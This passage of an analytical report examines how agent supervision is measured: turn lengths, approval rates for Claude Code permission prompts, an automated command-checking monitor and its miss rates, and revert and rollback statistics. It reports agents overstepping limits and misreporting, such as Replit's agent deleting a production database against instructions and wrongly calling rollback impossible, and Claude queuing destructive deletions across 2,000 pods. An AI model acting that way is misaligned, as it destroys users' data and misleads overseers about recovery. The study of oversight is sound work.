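Developers appear in Baumann and colleagues' data only if they installed a particular logging tool and published the results. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool. Sessions are also missing if the developer abandoned the agent's work, because the tool saves its logs with finished code. The dataset contains about 229,000 prompts, so fewer than 230 turns lie above the 99.9th percentile, and a few unusual developers could shift that percentile substantially.

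Long turns don't necessarily contain much work. In a small sample of the longest turns, Jellyfish Research found an agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. The company also reports that in 83% of the longest turns, the person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Some of this difference comes from turn length alone, since two minutes of typing is most of a three-minute turn but only about 2% of a 94-minute one. A developer who watches the screen without typing also counts as inactive.

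Business spending is more indirect evidence of how much agents work alone. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, to see which days businesses use AI. Sunday's share of the week's tokens (the units of text that models process) fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

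The data make it unlikely that agents running around the clock account for most of these businesses' AI use. If such agents used the same number of tokens every day, a seventh of their use, or 14.3%, would fall on a Sunday. Only 6.3% of the businesses' tokens were used on Sundays. Even if these agents used all of those, they would account for 44% of all tokens (6.3 divided by 14.3). The real share is probably far lower, since some people work on Sundays.

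But weekend use can grow even while its share falls. If total use had grown fivefold over the period, Sunday use would have more than tripled. The weekly pattern also doesn't show whether anyone supervises agents on weekdays. An agent that answers customers by itself would do less at weekends if fewer customers contacted it then.

### An agent that wakes every ten minutes

Token counts and turn lengths are especially poor ways to detect an agent that does very little for a very long time. One long run that Jellyfish Research examined was a job that checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

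Suppose the wholesaler sets up an agent like this to find and pay urgent invoices. It wakes every ten minutes, works for 30 seconds and goes back to sleep. The clerk who set it up doesn't look at it again for 30 days, and it has a working bank token the whole time.

The agent runs six times an hour, or 6 × 24 × 30 = 4,320 times in the month. At 30 seconds per run, it works for 36 hours. If a clerk would need a minute for each check, the same checks would take the clerk 72 hours.

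| Quantity | Over 30 days |
|---|---|
| Clock time of each turn | 30 seconds |
| Agent-hours | 36 |
| Human time | 72 hours |
| Unattended time | 720 hours |

This agent would seem closely supervised in a list of turn lengths, because all its turns are shorter than Claude Code's median. Adding its 4,320 turns to the data would lower the percentiles.

Under OpenAI's method, the month would total 36 agent-hours if the software recorded each waking as a separate turn, but 720 if it recorded the whole month as one turn, because the nine-and-a-half-minute gaps between wakings would then count as running time. OpenAI also assigns a turn's whole duration to the day it began, so all 720 hours could appear on the first day.

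In practice, all of these studies might leave the agent out. Anthropic measures turn lengths only in interactive sessions, and in its June study it describes the non-interactive use it leaves out as "a substantial share of activity". Johnston and colleagues exclude turns that run as part of a batch script, and Baumann and colleagues remove data that seem to come from automated bots. These exclusions make sense for studying how people work with agents, but they remove many of the agents most likely to run unattended for days.

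Even when an agent is included, software may count automated messages as human input. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents carried out research projects. Each run took between 6.5 and 11.7 active hours to produce a draft, and one also spent 6.3 hours waiting because of usage limits. The human only entered an API key and opened the terminal, but a second agent, which managed the runs, sent 19 messages to restart the work or pass on reviews. A provider that counted those messages as human input would divide the runs into much shorter turns and report 19 human interventions.

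### What a provider should publish

A provider should publish the median and the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of turn length, with the number of turns and users behind them. It should also report the share of total running time spent in long turns. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, the long turn is 0.1% of turns but nearly 6% of the running time.

It could report the same percentiles for a fixed group, such as everyone who joined before 2026, to separate changes in behaviour from growth in the number of users. It would also have to state how it treats gaps, sub-agents and automated messages, and give separate figures for each model and for non-interactive use.

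For unattended time, counts of agents that pass fixed limits would be more useful than percentiles, because a few thousand agents that run for weeks could disappear among millions that stop after a minute. Four limits would cover most of the situations that matter:

| Time since the last human input | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The person has probably turned to other work |
| 24 hours | The agent has run through a night and a working day |
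| 3 days | The agent has run for longer than a normal weekend |
| 30 days | A monthly check, if there is one, may have missed it |

The count should include agents that are idle between tasks. The wholesaler's payment agent would then pass the first three limits within three days and reach the fourth at the end of the month. The count would still miss reviews that happen elsewhere, but the provider can see when an agent last received a message, and for its own products it should be able to record whether a person or a timer sent the message.

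## Approval rates: what Claude Code's permission prompts reveal

An agent can also stop in the middle of a turn to ask for permission. Before running a command that deletes old files, for example, Claude Code can show the user the command and wait for approval. Anthropic has published several figures on how often people approve these requests. The figures are hard to interpret as a measure of supervision without knowing which actions the prompts covered and whether anybody read them.

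### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

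Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

That may well be part of the explanation, but the two figures are separate averages. If the extra interruptions came mainly from sessions where people still approved each action, that would count against Anthropic's reading, because people would not be paying extra attention to the auto-approved sessions. Longer turns also give people more time to interrupt, even if they watch no more closely. Anthropic itself mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

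Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% because they had received enough help.

The users with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. If they auto-approved freely from their first week, the average auto-approval rate would rise with experience even if nobody had changed their habits. Following the same people over time would show whether their habits change.

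The Decoder, however, concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt nine per cent of turns, nearly twice the five per cent for new users, but that still leaves 91 turns in 100 uninterrupted. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct, so few interventions don't necessarily mean poor supervision.

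Claude can also stop to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Baumann and colleagues found the opposite order in sessions that open-source developers shared. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users objected to the result after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Counts of approvals and interruptions don't include this kind of supervision. Objecting afterward works for code, which the developer can still fix, but would be too late for a payment.

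*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives some evidence against the idea that people who approve less make up for it elsewhere. It asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 possible pairings, developers who gave more autonomy also approved more often without close review. They were also no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. But 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, which fits Anthropic's account. These habits are self-reported, and only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

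### Users approve 97% of prompts but only 61% of plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans, which outline the work Claude proposes to do. Anthropic concludes that many people click through the prompts by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users' responses to plans show that they read some of what Claude shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, while they seldom have a reason to refuse a command that runs a routine test. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore reflects what Claude was asking as well as how carefully people read it.

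Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, had reported that users approved 93% of prompts. Refusals therefore fell from 7% to 3% of prompts in about five months. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands.

The people who see the prompts may have changed too. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and sessions that stay in that mode add almost nothing to the 97%. About 62% of users had at some point used this mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer).

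The approval rate can fall when developers who approve every prompt switch their prompts off. Suppose 100 developers see 100 prompts each, and 75 of them refuse four prompts each while the other 25 refuse none. The approval rate is 97%. If those 25 switch their prompts off, the remaining developers still refuse 300 prompts, but out of 7,500 instead of 10,000, so the approval rate falls to 96%. The group appears slightly more careful, although a quarter of it no longer reviews anything.

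All of these approval figures are Anthropic's own. The outside studies in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* used the company's data but looked at other questions.

### Why an approval rate measures so little

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses that one and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 99.9%. A careless reviewer who approves everything has a rate of 100%, which is only a tenth of a percentage point higher.

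An approval rate of 97% is no more informative, as two more imaginary reviewers show:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous prompt | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses the dangerous prompt and 29 safe ones | 97% | 100% |

The reason is clear from how the rate is made up:

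approval rate = 1 − (dangerous share × detection rate) − (safe share × false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of dangerous prompts that the reviewer refuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe prompts they refuse. Since 99.9% of the prompts are safe, the approval rate depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. Somebody who refuses prompts because they dislike Claude's coding style will have a lower approval rate than somebody who reads every command and refuses only the dangerous ones.

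To measure detection, a researcher has to know which prompts are dangerous, and the simplest way is to plant some. If a reviewer sees 100 planted cases and stops 90, we can estimate the detection rate at 90%, give or take about six percentage points, however rare real dangers are.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In one test of this kind, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

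Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). From these totals and the numbers that Anthropic gives for disagreements, we can work out all four combinations:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

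Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the automated check alone.

The testers also stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't explain in its article how it decided when each dangerous prompt appeared. If people who clicked faster got through more prompts before a dangerous one appeared, some of the fall would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

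With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points. Whether developers would do equally badly in their own work is much less certain. The testers could have been careless because they had none of their own files or customers to lose, but they could also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic makes both the agent and the check, and it had a decision to justify, because it published the results when announcing that the check would become the default.

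A detection rate should also be reported with a false alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would detect 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's announcement gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the check in this study. In March, the company reported that an earlier version of the check had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. If we combine that figure with the 89% detection rate and again assume that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the check would approve about 99.5% of commands. That is a higher approval rate than that of Claude Code's users, yet the check would stop a far larger share of dangerous commands than the testers did.

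The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's March article describes 52 cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch some mistakes in real work.

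Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. The order could be reversed across all sessions if the safety systems flagged the two groups at different rates. For example, if they flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 4% of the others, serious harm would have occurred in 0.06% of manual sessions and 0.10% of those with the automated check. People also chose their own mode, and those working on sensitive systems may have been more likely to keep manual approval.

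Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check in a two-week project with Anthropic. The check's miss rate on deliberately hostile cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. This is useful evidence about the check, but not about how well people would have done on the same cases.

### "Approved" no longer means that a person approved

Anthropic calls the automated check auto mode. The August 2026 change of default applied first to its Pro, Max and Team plans. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that auto mode would remain optional at first for large companies and for people who use Claude through cloud providers, so that administrators could evaluate it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode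 on every plan unless a setting changes this. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

Auto mode sends only some actions to the check. Claude can read and search files without it because those actions are on a fixed list, and the user's stored rules allow some others. Claude can also edit files inside the project folder, where the developer can review the changes afterwards. Most other actions, such as running shell commands or using outside services, go to the check. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick filter clears most actions, and the check reasons at greater length about the rest.

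When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

Suppose a developer at the wholesaler has Claude Code update the software that connects the invoice agent to the accounting package. The agent attempts 1,000 actions:

| Decision source | Actions allowed |
|---|---|
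| Fixed list or stored rule | 700 |
| Automated check | 285 |
| Developer | 10 |
| Total | 995 |

The check blocks the other five. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would show 99.5% of the actions as accepted, and an auditor might assume that the developer had accepted them, although she decided on only ten. If she had bypassed the prompts altogether, the log might look almost the same, even though nothing had reviewed most of the actions. Lists and stored rules could already accept actions without a person before August, but the new default makes the auditor's assumption wrong for far more actions.

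The log therefore has to record the decision source, meaning who or what decided whether each action could run. The six possible values in an earlier version of Anthropic's telemetry documentation covered settings, automatic scripts and several kinds of user decision, but not an automated check. Anthropic's newer documentation for Claude Cowork adds the permission mode and the check's verdict, so a company that collects these records can separate the check's decisions from a person's. Some actions in auto mode have no verdict, so an auditor still needs the decision source.

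A stored rule should include the date it was created and who created it. If a developer clicked "don't ask again" in March, she in a sense allowed the command that runs in November, but she didn't know the circumstances in which it would run. Counting the November command as human-approved would treat a decision she made about something else eight months earlier as a decision about that command.

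The new default also affects comparisons with earlier figures. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* states that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. The human approval rate may also fall without people becoming more careful, if they now see mostly the unusual actions that the check has blocked.

The change makes it possible to test Anthropic's interpretation of its February figures, which is that people who stop approving each action start monitoring instead. New users on these plans now begin without approving each action, so if Anthropic is right, they should interrupt more than 5% of turns, the rate it found among earlier beginners. If they still interrupt about 5% of turns, they have stopped approving without monitoring more, and total supervision has fallen. Anthropic has the data to check this, but it would need to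 compare users with similar tasks and turn lengths.

### Which actions should still need a person

In February, Anthropic argued that it was too early for rules to prescribe how people must supervise agents. It said that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Policymakers, it argued, should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes), and long-running models are more useful if they don't keep stopping.

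Still, the argument against requiring approval for every action is strong. People who stop 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts provide little protection, and a law that required hundreds of prompts a day would produce many approvals that protect just as little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let everything run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

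Human approval is still useful for some actions. A person may know things that the automated check can't see, such as that the firm is in a legal dispute with a supplier. Some actions could also do so much harm if they go wrong that even a small improvement in detection is worth a short delay, and if they are rare, asking about them won't wear people out. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its March article says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. Claude Code also always asks before using a tool if an explicit rule requires the user's approval.

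Developers seem to want the same division. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote. Requiring approval for critical changes therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them.

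Better prompts might help. In 31 of the 290 reports about mishandled files, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive person couldn't have made an informed decision. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists forms of oversight beyond approving or rejecting an action, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts, changing a proposed action and having the agent flag anything irreversible. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines standing rules that users write for different kinds of consequence. A rule can settle a decision in advance or require the agent to ask the user when it comes up.

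The wholesaler could apply this to its payments. If its clerk had to approve all 2,000 on a Monday, she would probably be approving them by reflex before lunch. The firm could instead ask her only about the 20 that go to new or changed bank accounts. Each prompt would show the old and new account details side by side and warn that the bank may be unable to recover the money. The firm could also occasionally add a false payment that the bank would never receive, and record whether she stops it. After a year it would have an estimate of how many wrong payments she catches, which it could not get from her approval rate.

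## Rollback: measuring what can be undone and what was

The harm from an agent's mistakes depends partly on what people can undo. A wholesaler, for example, may recover a wrong payment that its clerk approved. Companies seldom publish figures on what can be undone. The best evidence comes from software development, because developers keep a history of their changes, including those they later reverse.

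### Five meanings of "reversible"

People may call an action reversible because it could in principle be undone, or because someone has tested a way to undo it, which is a much stronger claim. A company might count every rollback it attempted or only those that worked, and even a successful rollback can leave some losses unrecovered.

Suppose that at 3 p.m. the wholesaler's agent deletes the supplier database, emails a confidential price list to the wrong customer and pays €3,000 to the wrong supplier.

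| | Deleted database | Sent email | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible in principle | Yes, if a copy exists | No, once another company has it | Yes, if the recipient returns the money |
| Tested restore | The firm rebuilt the database from a backup in a drill last month | None | None, as the firm has never tried to recall a payment |
| Rollback attempted | An engineer loads last night's backup | The clerk asks the customer to delete the email | The clerk asks the bank to recall the money |
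| Rollback worked | Yes, by 6 p.m. | No, since the customer has read it | Yes, after two weeks |
| Remaining loss | Everything entered since midnight, and three hours' work | The customer knows the prices | A bank fee and some of the clerk's time |

The firm could truthfully report that two of its three attempted rollbacks worked. That report would omit that the firm lost 15 hours of entries and that the email may turn out to be the most expensive of the three mistakes.

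Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. This estimate covers only whether somebody could undo an action in principle. Claude judged this from the requests, which rarely show whether a deployer has a working backup.

Whether a command can be undone also depends on the state of the project when it runs. In Git, a program developers use to store versions of their code, the command `git reset --hard` throws away any changes that haven't been saved as a version. If everything has been saved, nothing is lost. Anthropic has therefore given Claude Code's automated check access to the state of the project, so that it can check what such a command would discard. A count based only on the type of command would put resets that lose work in the same category as resets that don't.

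### Output doubled while the revert rate stayed flat

When a change to a program causes trouble, developers can revert it by making a new change that restores the old code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of these reverts to study a software company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI in June 2025. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

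The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, though we might expect it to have risen if the extra code had been much worse.

The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall even as the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A developer who used to make 50 pull requests a month, one of them a revert, would now make 90, including 1.4 reverts on average. The share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%.

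He and colleagues counted pull requests that undo earlier work. They report that after the target was announced, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This doesn't measure how often AI-written code is itself reverted. The result is consistent with developers reverting AI-written code by hand every day.

As a second check, the researchers looked for later bug fixes. In the seven days after an AI-labelled pull request was merged (added to the main code), its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that these developers were simply busier. After adjustment, the remaining difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The check is crude because the data don't show whether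 the fix touched the same files, and fixes by colleagues aren't counted.

Other results from the same company make the flat revert rate less reassuring. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new AI-written ones. Developers can also only revert mistakes that a person or tool notices, and people looked at less of the code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review spread to about 84%.

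He and colleagues seem right to treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and to acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes miss some defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

### Reverts and fixes in open-source projects

Public projects allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can follow a change after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from people in popular projects on GitHub in 2025.

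They first looked for later pull requests that had the label "fix", edited at least one of the same files and were merged within 30 days. Among the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had such a follow-up. To determine whether the later change repaired a problem that the earlier one had caused, two of the researchers read a sample of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. Only 4.5% of the agent pull requests had a follow-up that made such a repair, about a fifth of the rate found from labels and shared files.

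Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and people over the same period. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an uncertainty range of 1.10 to 2.39. The agents' changes probably needed more repairs, but the odds could be anywhere from slightly higher to more than double.

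Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked at reverts within 90 days of merging and got a result that points the other way:

| Who opened the pull request | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

The pooled rate for the five agents is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, mainly because Codex accounts for three quarters of the agents' merged pull requests. Only Codex's and Devin's rates differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain. Both studies use AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests, so someone could cite the same collection to argue either that agents' code needs more correction than people's or that it needs less.

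Both results can be true, since developers may fix an agent's mistakes rather than remove its work. But Kraishan's measure is weaker. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it changed most and searched that file's later commit messages for apparent reverts. In a file that changes often, a revert of another developer's work could count against the agent. Teams also choose which tasks each agent gets, so Devin's higher rate may partly reflect harder tasks.

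Some researchers avoid deciding what counts as a fix by measuring how long lines of code last before anyone changes them, but this involves even more choices. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 defensible ways. When they treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across projects showed that developers changed Devin's sooner. But developers often change thousands of lines in a project at once, and only three of the 22 analyses still showed a difference after accounting for this.

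The choice of files to count can matter just as much. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Rahman and colleagues found that developers later changed 30.1% of the lines people had added. Including third-party code and automatically generated files raised this to 50.3%, while the share for lines added by agents stayed at about 23%. A changed line isn't necessarily a mistake, because developers also change code to add features.

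### What a revert misses

A developer who finds a fault may write a new version instead of reverting the old one, perhaps without mentioning the fault. Kraishan's search would miss that fix. A company may also revert good code because its plans have changed. The number of reverts can therefore be higher or lower than the number of mistakes.

A revert restores the code but doesn't undo what the code did while it was running. Suppose a coding agent changes a wholesaler's invoice software on Monday so that it pays some invoices twice. A developer notices on Thursday and reverts the change in five minutes. The code's history shows a complete rollback, but 60 duplicate payments have left the bank, and a clerk could need a month to recover most of them.

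Revert rates are of little use for measuring agents that send emails or move money, because actions such as paying a stranger can't be tried out and then taken back. They are useful for software because changes are recorded and easy to undo, so a developer can try an agent's code and remove it the same afternoon.

### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from production ones.

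The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin had not tested a restore, so he could not have known this. If he had believed the agent, the records would have shown a permanent loss and no attempted rollback. A model's opinion on whether an action can be undone is therefore weak evidence, and so are the judgements behind the 0.8% figure.

Press reports of the incident generally gave no exact recovery time. A proper record would include the times of the deletion, its discovery and the completed restore, and list anything still missing. An insurer or regulator could then distinguish a ten-minute interruption from a week without customer records.

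Such cases become public because somebody chooses to talk about them, so they can't show how often agents destroy data. Companies also prevent some losses before they occur. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The automated check stopped the commands, so there was nothing to roll back. Blocked actions need a separate count because a count of rollbacks omits them, even when the agent attempted something far more destructive than most of the mistakes people undo, as it did here.

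### How Anthropic scores the severity of harm

Anthropic graded harmful actions from 0 to 10 when it compared manual approval with the automated check. It describes three points on the scale:

| Score | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Harm to a production system | Deleting rows from a production database |
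| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of a company's source code |

This scale is more informative than a yes-or-no judgement of reversibility, which would put a meeting reminder that nobody can unsend in the same category as a leak of source code. But it combines how much an action affects with whether anyone can undo it. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, even though a firm with a tested backup might recover them in ten minutes and a firm without one might never recover them. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because losing the file hardly matters, even though it may be impossible to reverse if there is no copy.

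Among the flagged sessions Anthropic compared, 6.3% of those under manual approval involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. Anthropic defined "serious" as a severity score of at least 7 and used a separate scale to measure how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It says the gap was present at every severity level it tested.

Besides being selected by flagging, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A company that handles sensitive records may well have refused, in which case its sessions would be missing. An AI model did the grading, and Anthropic's article gives no error rate for it.

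The scores also rate the action rather than the loss it eventually causes. To find out whether the 6.3% led to lasting losses, Anthropic would have to ask the users what they recovered. It could then report two numbers for each incident: the severity at the time and the loss remaining a month later.

### Recording what became of the work

A list of rollbacks covers only the work that somebody tried to undo. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, proposes recording a "disposition" for each use of an agent, meaning what became of its work. There are five possible values, which in the wholesaler's case might look like this:

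| Disposition | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Completed without review | The agent pays an invoice and nobody checks it |
| Reviewed and accepted | The clerk reads a drafted payment and sends it |
| Overridden | The clerk replaces the agent's amount with her own |
| Escalated | The agent passes a disputed invoice to the clerk, as its instructions require |
| Abandoned | The work stops halfway through |

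A value can be good or bad, depending on the system. If the wholesaler wants a clerk to check every foreign payment, a foreign payment marked "completed without review" has bypassed her. For small domestic payments, the same value may mean that the agent is working as intended.

Young is especially concerned about a pattern in which agents complete nearly everything, while people override almost nothing and review a shrinking share of the work. This would look like a great success on most dashboards, but it could equally mean that nobody is examining the work and errors are reaching customers.

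The proposal is a specification that nobody has yet tested, and Young acknowledges two obstacles. To record an override, the software has to link the agent's output to something a person did later, perhaps in another program, and many systems don't keep that link. There are also no published figures for a normal override rate. Studies of medical software find that doctors override around 90% of alerts, but dismissing a pop-up warning is very different from undoing work that an agent has finished. Companies that sell customer-service agents claim that their agents resolve between 40% and 85% of cases without help, but their definitions of "resolve" are inconsistent.

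Dispositions would also need updating. A payment that the clerk reviewed and accepted on Monday may turn out on Thursday to have gone to a thief. If the record stops on Monday, the payment will still count as a success. The wholesaler could add an entry recording when someone noticed the error, whether the wholesaler tried to recover the money, and how much it got back.

### Fewer rollbacks and more damage

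Even a complete record of rollbacks can be misleading if people overlook most errors. Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 100 of them are errors. The staff notice 40 of the errors and manage to roll back 30, so 70 remain.

The rollback rate is the product of three numbers:

rollback rate = error rate × share noticed × share of noticed errors undone

In this case it is 1% × 40% × 75%, or 0.3% of all actions. If the staff noticed only 10% of the errors, the rate would fall to 0.075%. A manager might think that the agent had improved, but more of its errors would be left uncorrected:

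| Situation | Errors | Noticed | Rolled back | Rollback rate | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice 40% | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.3% | 70 |
| Staff notice 10% | 100 | 10 | 7.5 on average | 0.075% | 92.5 on average |
| Four times the errors, and staff notice 10% | 400 | 40 | 30 | 0.3% | 370 |

The rollback rate is the same in the top and bottom rows, although more than five times as many errors remain in the bottom one. The flat revert rate that He and colleagues found is similarly ambiguous. AI-written code could have been no worse than the code before it, or it could have contained more mistakes, with people noticing a smaller share of them. That share probably fell less than human review did, because tests and customers also reveal faults, but the revert rate can't show which explanation is right.

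The wholesaler could estimate the share of errors its staff notice by auditing a random sample of actions. If an auditor examines 2,000 of the 10,000 actions and finds 20 errors, the full set probably contains about 100. If staff had already noticed eight of those 20, they are noticing around 40%. Because the sample contains so few errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so the firm would need to repeat the audit for several months or concentrate it on payments, where mistakes cost the most.

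It should also add up what the errors cost. Most of the 70 remaining errors may be wrong ledger codes that cost a few euros each to correct, while one unrecovered €5,000 payment could cost more than all the others together.

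## Agents inside AI companies: what outside assessors learned

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also run agents for their own research and engineering, and most of the figures cited so far leave these agents out. Anthropic's million tool calls came from customers of its API, Microsoft's registry covers the organisations that use Agent 365, and Stein counted tools that anyone can download. OpenAI's study of Codex is an exception because it gave separate running times for the company's own staff.

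Internal agents can reach systems that no customer's agent could. For example, the agent whose commands would have destroyed training jobs was working inside Anthropic. Some internal agents also use models that aren't available to customers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its staff were already working with unreleased models. Customer statistics for those months, even if perfect, would cover only older models.

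### METR's assessment of four companies

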